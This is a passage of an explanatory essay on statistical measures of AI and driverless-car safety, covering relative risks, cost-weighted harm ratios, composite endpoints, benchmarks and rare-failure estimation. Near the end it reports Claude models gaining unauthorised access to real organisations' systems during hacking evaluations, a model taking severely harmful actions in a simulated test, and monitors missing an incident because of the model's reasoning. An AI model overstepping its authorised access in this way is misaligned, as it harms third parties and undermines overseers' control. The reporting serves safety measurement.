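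The two rules can lead to different decisions. Sheps's rule supports applying the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine's 95% reduction in COVID-19 cases to other groups. An Israeli study also found that the vaccine multiplied the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, by 3.2. For a patient whose risk is already 1%, applying this relative risk gives a predicted risk of 3.2% after vaccination, while applying the survival ratio from the same study, 0.999973, gives 1.003%. Huitfeldt and colleagues point out that a doctor who used the 3.2% figure might wrongly advise this patient against the vaccine.

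With AI systems, the error can also make a harm look too small. The new office agent fails at 2% of irreversible actions, up from 1%. A customer whose own rate was 0.1% might expect it to double to 0.2%. But if the new version has a fault that spoils about 1% of actions that would have gone well, this customer's rate will rise to about 1.1%.

The model depends on two strong assumptions, that the intervention works in only one direction and that the switch is unrelated to the baseline risk. Huitfeldt and colleagues expect stable effects from drugs partly because humans evolved without them, which gives "untreated" a special status as the default. But they find no reason to expect a stable effect, on any scale, for a characteristic such as sex, which has no default state.

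The ratio can vary even for a filter that blocks bad actions, which seems to be the AI system most like a vaccine because it can prevent only failures that would otherwise occur (leaving aside the harmless requests it blocks). According to OpenAI's figures, the AutoReview filter cut Sol's failures on the computer-use test from 22.0% to 4.3%, a multiplier of 5.1, but Astra's only from 2.4% to 1.8%, a multiplier of 1.3. Applying Sol's multiplier to Astra would have predicted a failure rate of 0.5%, less than a third of the real one. Astra probably already avoided many of the mistakes that AutoReview catches, so the second assumption fails.

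Replacing one model with another is further from Sheps's examples, because the new model usually fixes some old failures and introduces others. Both equations then apply at once:

new rate = *b* × (1 − *q*) + (1 − *b*) × *h*

Suppose a new model fixes 90% of the old one's failures and spoils 0.5% of its successes:

| Baseline failure rate | New failure rate | Safety multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.45% | 6.9 |
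| 1% | 0.595% | 1.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.51% | 0.2 |

The same upgrade makes the system almost seven times safer on hard tasks and five times more dangerous on tasks that the old model almost always got right. A developer who tests mainly on hard prompts would see only the first row. The developer can estimate *q* and *h* by running both models on the same prompts and counting how many old failures the new model fixes and how many old successes it turns into failures. OpenAI needed these two counts for its McNemar tests of GPT-5.5 Instant, so it could publish them with no extra work.

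## Why failures with unequal costs need weighting

The pooled ratio counts a deleted customer record and a badly worded letter as one failure each. The company has to put a cost on each kind of failure to find out whether the office agent's new version does less damage than the old one. Suppose a failed draft wastes $20 of somebody's time, a mistaken account change costs $500 to fix, and a botched irreversible action costs $200,000 on average.

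### The harm ratio

| Kind of failure | Cost of one | Failures, old version | Monthly loss, old | Failures, new version | Monthly loss, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | $20 | 18,000 | $360,000 | 900 | $18,000 |
| Account changes | $500 | 990 | $495,000 | 495 | $247,500 |
| Irreversible actions | $200,000 | 10 | $2,000,000 | 20 | $4,000,000 |
| All tasks | | 19,000 | $2,855,000 | 1,415 | $4,265,500 |

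Each total is that version's *expected harm*, and the *harm ratio* is the new total divided by the old one, here 1.49. The new version fails 13.4 times less often but does about 50% more damage.

The same figure follows from the relative risks. Let *h* be a class's share of the baseline's expected harm and *r* the relative risk within that class:

harm ratio = sum over all classes of (*h* × *r*)

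For the office agent, that is 0.126 × 0.05 + 0.173 × 0.5 + 0.701 × 2 = 1.49. Irreversible actions have a weight of 0.70 here, more than 1,300 times their weight in the pooled ratio, which counts every failure equally.

The company may doubt the $200,000 figure, so it can calculate the cost at which the two versions do equal harm. Each month the new version avoids 17,100 drafting failures and 495 mistaken account changes, which would have cost $589,500 in total, but it adds 10 irreversible failures. The two versions therefore do equal harm if an irreversible failure costs $58,950, and the new version does more harm if the cost is any higher.

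The company could also use each version for the actions it handles better. If the old version handles the irreversible actions and the new one handles everything else, the monthly loss is $2,265,500 and the harm ratio is 0.79. Someone who knows only that the overall harm ratio is 1.49 might reject the upgrade altogether and miss that saving.

Costs can change whether a system looks safer than the benchmark only when it does better on some classes of failure and worse on others. The harm ratio is a weighted average of the relative risks for each class, so it lies between the lowest and the highest of them. Waymo's cars have a lower crash rate than the human benchmark for every type of crash the company lists. If a crash of a given type costs the same whoever is driving, no set of costs for those types could raise the harm ratio above 1.

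Weighting can also make a system look better. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, and its figures imply about 81% fewer of the milder injury crashes. If a severe crash is 20 times as harmful as a milder one, the harm ratio is about 0.11, which corresponds to a multiplier of 9 instead of the unweighted 5.6.

A harm ratio can be imprecise because it can depend mostly on the class with the fewest events. In the example, 20 irreversible failures account for 94% of the new version's expected harm. If a real company saw 10 such failures in one month and 20 in another, chance could easily explain much of the difference. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.9 to 4.3 for the relative risk and from about 0.75 to 3.1 for the harm ratio. The pooled multiplier of 13.4 is far more precise, but it measures how often failures happen rather than how much harm they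 cause.

### Deaths and milder events in one count

Heart researchers also face this trade-off. Few patients die during a typical trial, so researchers often use a *composite endpoint*, which counts every patient who has at least one of several events, such as death, a heart attack or a procedure to reopen an artery. Counting more events lets a smaller trial detect an effect.

Ferreira-González, Busse and colleagues (2007), in *Problems with use of composite end points in cardiovascular trials*, examined 114 trials that six leading journals published between January 2002 and June 2003. Death was part of the composite in 112 of them. Eleven doctors sorted the events into five grades by their importance to patients:

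| Grade | Example | Typical rate without the treatment | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Death from any cause | 3.3% | 8% |
| Critical | Large heart attack | 3.3% | 7% |
| Major | Other non-fatal heart attack | 3.7% | 15% |
| Moderate | Procedure to reopen a coronary artery | 12.3% | 25% |
| Minor | Angina (chest pain) | 8.0% | 33% |

The milder events raised the composite result because they were both more common and easier to prevent. In 46 composites that mixed grave and mild events, the median reduction was 13% for death and critical events alone and 24% for the full composite. Of the 27 composites that showed a statistically significant benefit, only seven still did when the moderate and minor events were excluded. Some of that loss is expected because fewer events were counted, so the other 20 treatments may well prevent serious harm, but their trials had not demonstrated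 it.

One trial, which closely resembles the office agent case, compared irbesartan, a blood pressure drug, with amlodipine in people with diabetes and kidney disease. Irbesartan cut the combined risk of worsening kidney function, kidney failure or death by 24%. It reduced the mildest of the three, a doubling of a waste product in the blood, by 39%, while deaths rose by 5%. The interval for deaths runs from a 22% fall to a 42% rise, so irbesartan may not have caused any extra deaths. But a doctor who read only the combined result could easily believe that the drug saved lives.

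In another trial, of radiation for blocked bypass grafts, composite events fell from 43 with placebo to 22 with treatment. Deaths and heart attacks fell only from 6 to 5, so almost the whole benefit was in repeat procedures. Ferreira-González and colleagues found no significant link between such mismatches and industry funding, so researchers don't need a commercial motive to produce a misleading composite.

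Trials continued to combine events of unequal importance after the practice was criticized. *Definition, reporting, and interpretation of composite outcomes in clinical trials*, a BMJ review of 40 trials from 2008, judged that 28 did so, and 20 of those combined death with hospital admission. Only one trial gave a good rationale for its choice of events.

### Ranking outcomes instead of pricing them

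Weighting outcomes by severity would be the direct remedy, but doctors have struggled to agree on how many hospital stays are as bad as one death. *The win ratio in cardiology trials* (Pocock, Gregson and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a main reason why weighted measures never became widely used. The *win ratio*, which Pocock and others introduced in 2012, needs only a ranking of outcomes from worst to mildest.

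The method compares every patient in the treatment group with every patient in the control group. If one of the pair died earlier, the other wins. If neither died while both were in the trial, the pair is compared on the next outcome on the list, such as the first hospital admission, and so on. A pair with no difference on any outcome is a tie. The win ratio is the treatment group's wins divided by its losses. In a trial of a new kind of heart valve implant against standard care, each group had 179 patients, which makes 32,041 pairs. The win ratio was 1.87, and only 11.7% of pairs tied.

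Ajufo, Nayak and Mehra (2023), in *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials*, object that the ranking decides only the order of comparison. Once a pair has a winner, a win on the mildest outcome counts as much as a win on death. Their main example is TRILUMINATE, a trial of a clip for leaking heart valves, which reported a win ratio of 1.48:

| Outcome, in order of rank | Wins for the clip | Losses |
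|---|---|---|
| Death or valve surgery | 2,884 | 2,644 |
| Hospital admission for heart failure | 1,948 | 2,871 |
| Large improvement on a quality-of-life questionnaire | 6,516 | 2,128 |
| All | 11,348 | 7,643 |

The clip lost on hospital admissions but won overall because of the questionnaire, which patients answered knowing whether they had received the clip. The win ratio also leaves out the 11,634 pairs that tied. Ajufo and colleagues would give half of the ties to each side, which lowers the result to 1.28. Pocock and colleagues consider that figure hard to interpret and prefer to report the difference between wins and losses alongside the ratio. For TRILUMINATE, the difference is 12 percentage points.

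A long list of outcomes makes the problem worse. DAPA-MI tested the drug dapagliflozin in 4,017 people after a heart attack. The researchers had planned to count deaths from heart disease and admissions for heart failure, but too few occurred, so they switched to a ranking of seven outcomes that ended with weight loss. The win ratio was 1.34 and highly significant, mostly because of the weight loss. The drug had no detectable effect on the original endpoint.

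Ranking failures by severity doesn't help at all for the office agent. This method pairs a random task done by the old version with a random task done by the new one, and compares them first on irreversible failures, then on account changes, then on drafting. About 98% of pairs tie because neither task failed. The new version wins 1.90% of pairs and loses 0.14%, a win ratio of 13.6, which is slightly higher than even the pooled multiplier. The ranking can affect the result only when both tasks in a pair fail, and failures are so rare that this almost never happens.

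Comparing whole months reverses the result. The new version would lose most pairs of months, because it typically has 20 irreversible failures a month and the old one has 10. The drafting failures it avoids would count only when two months tied on the more serious classes of failure. So the result depends on an arbitrary choice of unit, and neither comparison shows whether 10 more irreversible failures outweigh 17,595 fewer failures of the other kinds.

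### How AI benchmarks treat severity

AI developers mostly count failures without grading their severity. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) relied mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels, such as earlier research or an industry standard. The other 22 used the researchers' own judgment or labels from a language model, or gave no reason.

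Weighting failures by severity grade can also mislead, because the grades may not be proportional to costs. Suppose the company graded drafting failures 1, account failures 3 and irreversible failures 5, and added up the points. The old version would score 21,020 and the new one 2,485, so the vendor could claim that the new version is 8.5 times safer "after adjusting for severity". On this scale, an irreversible failure is only five times as bad as a drafting failure, though it costs 10,000 times as much.

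Yu and colleagues therefore recommend that benchmark designers say whether the steps of a scale represent equal increases in harm, multiples of harm, or a threshold for catastrophe. They suggest borrowing from established scales, such as the one trauma doctors use for injuries. In their test of how chatbots answer American teenagers about mental health, they started with a clinical scale of 0 to 3 and asked experts to convert it into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. The top grade counts ten times as much as the lowest grade above zero, and anyone who disagrees can substitute other weights.

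The testing firm Artificial Analysis launched the most prominent recent attempt at a single safety score, its Safety Index, on 1 December 2026. According to the firm's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines four public evaluations with one of its own, which tests whether refusals hold up against common tricks for getting around them. Each model's score is a mean of its refusal rate on harmful requests and its compliance rate on harmless ones. The mean gives more weight to refusals, but it doesn't weight failures by their cost. Without the compliance rate, a model that refused everything would score highest.

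Which model scores higher can depend on how much weight the composite score gives to refusing harmful requests. In a hypothetical example, model A refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 92% and answers 98%. If refusing harmful requests gets three quarters of the weight, both models score 93.5. A scores higher if it gets more weight, and B scores higher if it gets less. Even when the scores are equal, A answers only a quarter as many harmful requests as B, a safety multiplier of 4 that the composite score doesn't show.

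This weighting balances two kinds of error, answering a harmful request and refusing a harmless one. It doesn't account for some harmful answers being worse than others, and a refusal rate alone counts every harmful request equally. Artificial Analysis reduces this problem by restricting the index to harms that almost everyone condemns, including help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. It leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right answer is a matter of judgment, and data privacy, which depends heavily on context. It also leaves harmful tool calls for later versions. A company choosing an office agent would learn little from the index about irreversible mistakes, which an agent can make while carrying out a harmless request.

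Scale Labs, which developed the FORTRESS benchmark used in one of the five evaluations, reports the two errors separately. Its leaderboard ranks models by how readily they produce harmful content and shows the rate of needless refusals in parentheses.

### Measuring an agent's losses

Two proposals from late 2026 would assess AI agents by their losses. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, start from the value of the tasks that a system completes correctly and subtract the costs of computing, retries, human review and failures. They calculate the cost of failures as in the office agent's table, multiplying the probability of each kind of failure by its cost and adding the results.

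They subtract cost from value because dividing value by cost can favor a system that does little at low cost. In their example, one system completes 20% of requests at 1 cent per request, another completes 90% at 10 cents, and each correct answer is worth a dollar. Value divided by cost is 20 for the first system and 9 for the second. Value minus cost is 19 cents per request for the first and 80 cents for the second, which ranks the second system higher, matching the choice an operator would make.

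Abbas and colleagues assign costs only to failures whose cost people can justify in a common unit, such as wasted staff time. For a severe clinical error or a leak of sensitive personal data, they set a maximum probability instead and reject any system that exceeds it, regardless of how much money it saves. If the company capped irreversible failures at 15 per million tasks, the old office agent would pass with 10 and the new one would fail with 20. The company wouldn't need the $200,000 figure, but it would have to justify the cap of 15. The proposal is conceptual, and Abbas and colleagues ran no experiment.

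*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps three kinds of loss separate (failed tasks, harmful actions and computing costs) and estimates from an agent's past records how a change to its safeguards would affect them. In an isolated test environment, records of 7,200 runs were not enough to decide on either of two new safeguards. Rerunning only the runs that the safeguards would have interrupted led to the same decisions as live tests, with half as many calls to the agent. When the records showed whether harm had occurred but not when, the highest level of harm compatible with them rose by up to 2.5 times. An operator who wants to weight failures by cost therefore has to decide what to record before the failures happen.

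### Who sets the costs

Critics of weighting can fairly say that it replaces a fact with an opinion. The number of failures is a matter of record, but the cost of a deleted record is open to argument, and the deployer usually supplies the estimate. With the other two costs unchanged, the choice of this one decides the result:

| Cost of an irreversible failure | Monthly loss, old version | Monthly loss, new version | Harm ratio |
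|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $905,000 | $365,500 | 0.40 |
| $40,000 | $1,255,000 | $1,065,500 | 0.85 |
| $58,950 | $1,444,500 | $1,444,500 | 1.00 |
| $200,000 | $2,855,000 | $4,265,500 | 1.49 |
| $1,000,000 | $10,855,000 | $20,265,500 | 1.87 |

A deployer could reach the first row honestly by counting only the $5,000 it would refund to a customer, and not what the customer lost. Abbas and colleagues warn that if the cost of a failure means the cost to the operator, a system can look efficient because the people it harms are cheap to compensate. They want the figure to cover everyone affected, and they want regulators, independent reviewers or the people at risk to help set it.

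Yu and colleagues' estimate of legal liability shows how far the two meanings can diverge. They take a model that fails on 0.6% of attempts to make it reproduce copyrighted text, and assume that about 0.2% of those failures lead to a claim. For a medium-sized platform, they estimate a liability of roughly $10,000 a year. This is 500 times smaller than it would be if every failure led to an equally costly claim. Replacing the average award of about $32,000 with a high one of $2.9 million multiplies the estimate by 92.

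Counting failures without assigning them costs still treats them all as equally costly, and few people would defend that choice if they saw it written down.

A company can still make it harder to pick convenient costs, for example by fixing them before anyone knows the results. In the LANDMARK trial, according to *Win ratio analysis for the 1-year composite endpoint*, ten physicians used a structured consensus method to rank four outcomes before the researchers analysed the one-year data, although the 30-day results were already public. The office agent's buyer could agree on costs with the vendor before a pilot begins, when neither side knows which class of failure will get worse.

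Another way is to publish the result over a range of costs, as in the table above, together with the cost at which the verdict changes. The company then only has to decide whether an irreversible failure costs more than $58,950, not whether it costs $200,000 or $1,000,000. That threshold shifts with the other two costs, but not drastically. If a mistaken account change costs $1,000 instead of $500, the threshold rises to $83,700. A range is less useful when the plausible costs lie on both sides of the threshold. In that case the company should keep the human check on irreversible actions, or leave those actions to the old version, until it has a better estimate.

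The vendor can also report each class separately, so that customers such as a hospital and a software firm can apply their own costs to the same figures. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports results by hazard. For example, it lists Google's Gemini 4 Neon with failure rates of 5.7% on chemical misuse, 6.2% on biological misuse and 8.0% on cheating at ordinary tasks. Separate figures are also the hardest to manipulate, although a vendor can still choose the classes. If it merged account changes and irreversible actions into one class, failures in that class would fall from 1,000 to 515, and the report would no longer show that irreversible failures had doubled.

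## Why a multiplier says little about rare, severe failures

Separating failures into classes and agreeing on how bad each class is helps only if somebody knows how often the worst failures happen. A safety multiplier is little help with that, because it depends almost entirely on common failures. Waymo's cars had about 182 injury crashes up to June 2026, and only about three of them caused a serious injury or a death. If there had been 30 severe crashes instead of three, the multiplier for all injury crashes would have fallen only from 5.6 to 4.9.

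### The rule of three

A test may turn up no severe failures at all, which doesn't mean that the failure rate is zero. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each task. The probability that *n* independent tasks all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we can set this probability to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

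When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*: after *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. (A two-sided 95% interval has a slightly higher upper end, 3.7/*n*.)

Suppose a third version of the office agent takes 1,000 irreversible actions in its first month and botches none. Its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or three failures a month. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the company would need 30,000 such actions without a failure, which would take two and a half years at that pace. The same arithmetic applies to OpenAI's hacking test, in which GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target. That result would be compatible with a rate as high as 3% if the test included 100 attempts, or 0.3% if it included 1,000.

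The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. We learn much less from a thousand slight variations on one task than from a thousand different tasks.

### How many miles it takes

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, uses the same formula to calculate how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. In 2013, Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 3 / 0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show the same for the injury rate.

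Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it lies below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human death rate. The relative uncertainty in a count shrinks only with the square root of the count, so the number of deaths needed is (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96.

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles, just short of the first of these distances, 275 million. Waymo says it now drives more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, 275 million miles would take about 16 months, and 8.8 billion would take about 42 years.

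But the 275 million miles have to be free of deaths, and Waymo's were not. Reyes Law, a Texas law firm, counts three fatal crashes involving the company's cars through August 2026:

- **San Francisco, January 2025.** According to Humanoid Liability, a website about robots and the law, a Tesla travelling at about 95 miles per hour hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo at a red light.
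- **Tempe, Arizona, September 2025.** A motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and another vehicle then struck and killed him, as Boing Boing (2025) relates from local news.
- **Dallas, August 2026.** A car hit a man who was crossing the street and pushed him into a Waymo coming the other way, according to the police account in FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*.

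None of these accounts suggests that the Waymo caused the crash. The crashes still belong in the comparison, because the figures for human drivers also include crashes those drivers did not cause.

The Dallas crash is excluded because it happened after June and outside the five areas Waymo reports on. That leaves two deaths in 271.3 million miles, or 0.74 per 100 million miles. The 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 2.7, so the true rate could be a twelfth of the RAND benchmark of 1.09 or more than double it. The benchmark is a rough match, since it includes freeways and counts each death once however many vehicles were involved. With two deaths, Waymo would have needed about 578 million miles to show a rate below the benchmark.

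Waymo agrees that it has too few miles to test for a difference in deaths, and it doesn't report deaths separately. It points to a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. That is encouraging, but a replay of human crashes can't reveal fatal mistakes that only a driverless car would make.

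The RAND figures are daunting mainly for small improvements, though they are sometimes read as proof that nobody can ever show a driverless car to be safe. Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, cites RAND's estimate of 5 billion miles to demonstrate a 20% reduction in deaths, and criticises such models for using a bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The 275-million-mile figure doesn't depend on a bell curve. If the true death rate were a fifth of the human one, a billion miles of driving would have a 98% chance of showing that it was lower. At its present pace, Waymo would reach a billion miles in about three and a half years.

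Another objection, from a contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, is that engineers already have reasons for confidence before a car goes on the road, so we should ask how much the miles add. Suppose a car's design is either safe, with 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles, or flawed, with 2. If engineers initially think there is a 10% chance that the design is flawed, 100 million miles without a death lower that chance to 1.8%, but if they start at 50%, the same miles lower it only to 14%. The contributor concedes that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on how much confidence people could justify beforehand.

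### Waymo's serious-injury crashes

Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so there is better evidence about them. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have. Based on its figures, that works out to about 3 such crashes, compared with 58 expected of human drivers. By Waymo's definition, the fatal crashes in San Francisco and Tempe should be two of the three.

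If we treat crashes as independent, a count of 3 has a 95% interval from 0.6 to 8.8. Dividing 58 by each end shows that "19 times fewer" is compatible with any multiplier from about 7 to about 94. One more crash would have lowered the multiplier from 19 to 14.5, and one fewer would have raised it to 29.

Even the low end is a large gain, with 85% fewer severe crashes. The absolute figure is also much steadier than the ratio: between 49 and 57 fewer crashes over the same distance. Someone deciding whether to let the cars into a city doesn't need to know whether the multiplier is 10 or 50, because nearly all of the benefit is there at 10. (These intervals treat the 58 as exact, which it isn't.)

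For single cities, the counts are too small for such confidence. Waymo lists a reduction of 100% in three of them because it recorded no severe crashes there. The rule of three shows how differently those three zeros should be read:

| City | Miles (million) | Severe crashes expected of human drivers | Severe crashes, Waymo | Lowest multiplier compatible with zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10.1 | 0 | 3.4 |
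| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0 | 0.6 |

In Atlanta, average human drivers would have had a 15% chance of having no severe crashes over the same distance. That chance was 30% when Waymo's blog called Atlanta "a clear illustration" of its safety, after 5.4 million miles in which average human drivers would be expected to have 1.2 severe crashes. The blog called the reductions in airbag and injury crashes there statistically significant, but it didn't claim this for severe crashes.

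Two of the cities with zero severe crashes may not stay at zero. In July 2026, a car in Los Angeles struck a pedestrian, crossed into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo. The pedestrian was seriously injured, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*, which draws on Waymo's report to the federal regulator. In October, two people in a car that ran into a stationary Waymo in Atlanta alleged serious injuries. Waymo counts a crash as severe only if a police report confirms the severity. If police reports confirm these injuries, both crashes would count, even though another driver set off each one. Los Angeles would go from "100% fewer" to about 90% fewer, and Atlanta to about 50% fewer, based on its June mileage. Waymo marks a case as "unknown" when it can't get the police report in time, and one missing report can noticeably change a total of only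 three.

### When a few failures do most of the harm

Knowing the number of severe failures isn't enough if some are far worse than others. In the previous section, the office agent's irreversible failures cost an average of $200,000. That could mean 20 failures that each cost about $200,000, or many cheap ones and an occasional disaster.

A *Pareto distribution* is a common way to describe the second pattern. It has a minimum cost *m* and a *tail index* α, and the share of failures that cost more than *x* is (*m*/*x*)^α. The lower the index, the heavier the tail. For α above 1, the worst share *q* of failures accounts for this share of total harm:

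*q*^(1 − 1/α)

The worst 1% of failures cause 66% of all the harm (0.01^0.091) if the tail index is 1.1, but 10% if it is 2. If the index is 1 or below, the theoretical average harm per failure is infinite, so the sample average doesn't converge as the company records more failures.

Suppose the agent's irreversible failures follow a Pareto distribution with an index of 1.1 and a true average cost of $200,000. The cheapest failure costs about $18,000, and half cost less than $34,000. Nearly three quarters cost less than $58,950, the average cost at which the old and new versions would do equal harm. A manager who looked at a handful of typical cases would probably conclude that the new version does less damage, even though it does about 50% more.

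Waiting a month wouldn't help much. The new version has 20 irreversible failures a month, and in 82% of months none would be among the costliest 1%, which each cost about $1.2 million or more. In those months, the recorded cost per failure would average about $69,000, roughly a third of the true average.

The index of 1.1 is an assumption, and a company would need data on many expensive failures to estimate its own index. It can still ask what the worst plausible failure would cost and whether anything limits the damage, such as a backup, a cap on payments or a delay before deletion. Such a limit caps the largest losses, so it can reduce expected harm more than a large reduction in the failure rate would. If every irreversible failure cost at most $100,000, the average cost in this example would fall from $200,000 to about $47,000.

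### The rosiglitazone dispute

When a single study has too few severe events, researchers can pool several studies. The dispute over rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug, shows how fragile the resulting ratio can be. Nissen and Wolski (2007), in *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death from Cardiovascular Causes*, combined 42 trials and found that the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher with the drug, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 98%. Sales collapsed, and regulators later restricted or suspended the drug.

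The result rested on 86 heart attacks among roughly 15,600 patients on rosiglitazone and 72 among roughly 12,300 in the comparison groups. Nissen and Wolski were right not to simply add up the trials, because the trials differed in how they divided patients between the groups. The crude totals give rates of 0.55% and 0.59%, which make the drug look slightly safer because of Simpson's paradox.

Their method had a different weakness. Many of the trials were small, and a trial with no events in either group contributes nothing to an odds ratio. Six trials without any heart attacks or deaths from heart disease therefore dropped out. Diamond, Bax and Kaul (2007) reanalysed the data in *Uncertain Effects of Rosiglitazone on the Risk for Myocardial Infarction and Cardiovascular Death*. They used *continuity corrections*, which add a small number to each count so that trials with zero counts can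 be included. The odds ratios fell and were no longer statistically significant.

In an invented example, a company runs five pilots, each with 1,000 tasks for an old system and 1,000 for a new one. In one pilot, the old system has 3 severe failures and the new one has 1. Neither system has any in the other four pilots.

| Treatment of the four pilots without failures | Safety multiplier |
|---|---|
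| Leave them out | 3.0 |
| Add 0.1 to each count of zero | 2.4 |
| Add 0.5 to each count of zero | 1.7 |

The correction adds the same number of invented failures to both systems, which pulls the multiplier towards 1, and the data don't determine whether to add 0.1 or 0.5. Leaving out the pilots without severe failures avoids this but exaggerates the absolute benefit. The new system prevents 2 failures per 1,000 tasks in the one pilot that had any, but only 0.4 per 1,000 across all five. The failure-free pilots provide little evidence about which system is safer, but they do show that severe failures are rare with both.

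Nissen and Wolski re-examined the question in 2010 using 56 trials. The odds ratio for heart attacks was 1.28, with an interval from 1.02 to 1.63, and a method that included trials without events gave almost the same result. For deaths from heart disease, the ratio fell from 1.64 in 2007 to 1.03. The 2007 ratio for deaths was based on 61 events, and the apparent effect nearly disappeared with more data, so the handling of trials without events was only part of the problem.

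### Anthropic's search for incidents

A developer can also look for rare failures in a larger body of records. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. The models were supposed to be in a closed simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet.

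Anthropic found these three incidents among about 141,000 transcripts, or records of test runs. In August, while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator, the company came across transcripts that its search had missed, from runs that also had internet access. They contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, mostly from other work such as training runs. A filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

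The apparent failure rate depends almost entirely on the denominator:

| What is counted | Number | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in the first review | 3 in 141,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Test runs involved in those incidents | 6 in 141,000 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Incidents among transcripts flagged in the wide scan | 4 in 9.2 million | 1 in 2.3 million |
| Incidents in the whole wide scan | 4 in 481 million | 1 in 120 million |

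The last rate is about 2,600 times lower than the first, although the models behaved no differently. In most of the added transcripts, the models had little or no opportunity to fail this way. Anthropic doesn't present 1 in 120 million as a failure rate, but a less careful company could advertise it as one.

There were more runs than incidents because one incident consisted of four runs of the same test against the same target. Those runs weren't independent, so the rule of three and the intervals above would overstate how much evidence they provide.

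To measure how a model behaves when a test environment has this flaw, we should divide by the number of runs with the flaw. In Anthropic's simulation of such a situation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, a safety multiplier of 2.7. The newer models always first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world.

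A failure can therefore be extremely rare overall but very likely in particular situations. Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation and reality, and its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The count of four is also a minimum, because a search finds only what its methods can recognise. New monitors that read a model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident when Anthropic tested them, because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as not real.

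### Estimating failures before they happen

Since 2025, several research groups have tried to estimate how often rare failures occur without waiting for them to happen. Language models suit this work because the same prompt can produce different answers, and even an answer that almost never appears has a probability.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability that a model responds to each prompt in a test set with a given bad behaviour. They then extrapolate how the highest probability grows as the set gets larger. If the riskiest of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of prompts rises tenfold, so the forecast is 10^−2.7 for 10,000 prompts and 10^−1.8, or 1.7%, for 100,000. In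 practice, Jones and colleagues fit a line through the ten riskiest prompts.

In tests on Claude models, the method forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts from samples of 100 to 1,000. For requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances, the forecast was within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

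Most of these tests measured only the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, rather than the probability of any harmful answer. The tests extrapolated by a factor of 1,000 at most, whereas a popular model may answer billions of prompts. The method also assumes that real users send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test set, but attackers have strong reason to send different ones.

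*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how many failures a test can miss when it samples only one answer per prompt. The study gave five small models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, but it complied at least once with 74% of them when it answered each one 10,000 times. The number of answers also changed the comparison between models. Phi-4 looked about 17 times safer than Llama-3.2-1B on single answers (1.0% against 16.6%), but only 3.7 times safer when a single harmful answer in 10,000 counted as a failure (27.1% against 99.5%).

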